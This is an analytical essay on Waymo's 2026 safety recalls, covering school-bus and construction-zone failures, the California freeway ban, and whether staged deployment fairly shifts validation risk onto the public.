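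Staying still for the bus and getting out of the way are both sensible demands, but they conflicted here, as stopping at a red light and making way for an ambulance can. A team that had reviewed only the prediction method, the part it changed, could easily have missed this conflict. Waymo's remedy gave staying still for the bus priority over getting out of the way. This suggests that the earlier order of priority was wrong, but the filing doesn't establish whether Waymo had specified the wrong order or had specified the right one and implemented it badly.

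Monitoring worked quickly at first. It detected the first known case on 22 September, engineers identified the behaviour in October, and every affected car had an update by 17 November. But the update may have been inadequate, and in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether it had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations in question happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

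### Construction zones and the freeway suspension

The construction-zone incidents are harder to explain. Waymo gave the following history of the first ones in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026):

- On 11 and 19 April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures.
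- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- On 16 June, it began updating the software, and on 25 June it began to return to freeways.

In its report to NHTSA, Waymo blamed the May incidents on software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. This leaves open whether the specification was at fault. It may have been wrong if the software detected the cones but ranked another hazard above them, but even a perfect rule about construction zones would have made no difference if the software didn't recognise the zone. The June update addressed both possibilities and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

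The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

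California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. The department noted that the incidents had recurred despite the corrective actions after May (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

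On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The table compares what the public accounts establish about these cases, the police blockade and an earlier flood recall, which appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026):

| Case | Established | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Cars entered closed lanes and could keep driving in them | Whether they missed the closure or ranked something else above it |
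| Police blockade | A car tried to pass the patrol vehicles | Whether it recognised what the police were doing |
| Officer directing traffic | A car followed an officer's directions, something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed | Whether any rule covered an officer who was out of sight |
| Flooded lanes | On faster roads, a car could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping | Whether the specification required it to stop |

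The flood recall comes closest to ruling out a perception failure, because the defect concerns cars that had detected the water. Even there, the specified rule may have been correct and a programmer may have failed to implement it.

In the third case, the software may have treated a police officer it couldn't detect as absent. This would be the closed-world assumption, which suits a railway timetable but not a road where a lorry can hide an officer. Waymo's published explanation doesn't go into that much detail.

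Waymo completed its update for directed intersections on 6 November, but Claims Journal reported on 23 November that the company was still working on the remedy for closed lanes. In the meantime, Waymo deals with the risk by keeping its cars off freeways. In terms of the reference model, it has limited the environment to places where it has more confidence in its domain assumptions. Inquisitr notes that longer routes on local roads will make rides more expensive for passengers.

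The reports list eleven closed-lane incidents that autumn but not how many closures the cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The number handled correctly will matter when Waymo asks to return, because even sixty closures without a mistake would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%.

### Who bears the cost of learning

Critics can fairly object that learning from incidents makes the public bear the consequences of incomplete validation. The woman in San Francisco, the road workers in California and the children getting off school buses hadn't agreed to take part in a test, and most of them get nothing from the company in return.

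Companies can reply that they release their cars in stages. Waymo's expansion process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Each stage limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect, and the company can stop before the next stage.

Delaying release can also cause harm. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is true, keeping them off the road until nobody can find another fault would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) adds that very cautious behaviour reduces mobility, and that developers can reduce the remaining risk but never eliminate it. The UN and EU approval rules it reviews don't require zero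 risk. They classify a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle.

This is a good reply to the demand for complete validation, but a low average doesn't show that the remaining risk is distributed acceptably. Road workers behind a line of cones rely on drivers to stay out of the coned-off area, and a fleet that is safer overall can still enter such areas more often.

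Staging also works less well for rare faults. If a fault causes a collision once every 10 million miles, a pilot fleet that drives one million miles has about a 10% chance of having such a collision. When the company expands, every car gets the same software, so the fault can spread faster than a bad habit among human drivers. Seven Waymo cars entered active construction lanes on a single day in May. In the school bus case, Waymo deployed the August release broadly in mid-September, before the first known incident.

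The objection is strongest when the situation was easy to foresee. In a "traffic break" like the one in San Francisco, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic while crews clear the road. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers being confused by one after moving to California, but still slowing down and staying behind the police. Hogan expects companies to solve such social situations as they encounter them, "recall by recall".

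Some gaps in a specification may only appear after release. But traffic breaks are routine for the California Highway Patrol, and one of its officers could have listed them as a scenario before the first driverless freeway ride. Waymo may have asked, and the car may have failed for another reason. If nobody asked, staged deployment is a poor excuse for the gap, because a conversation would have revealed it without putting anyone at risk.
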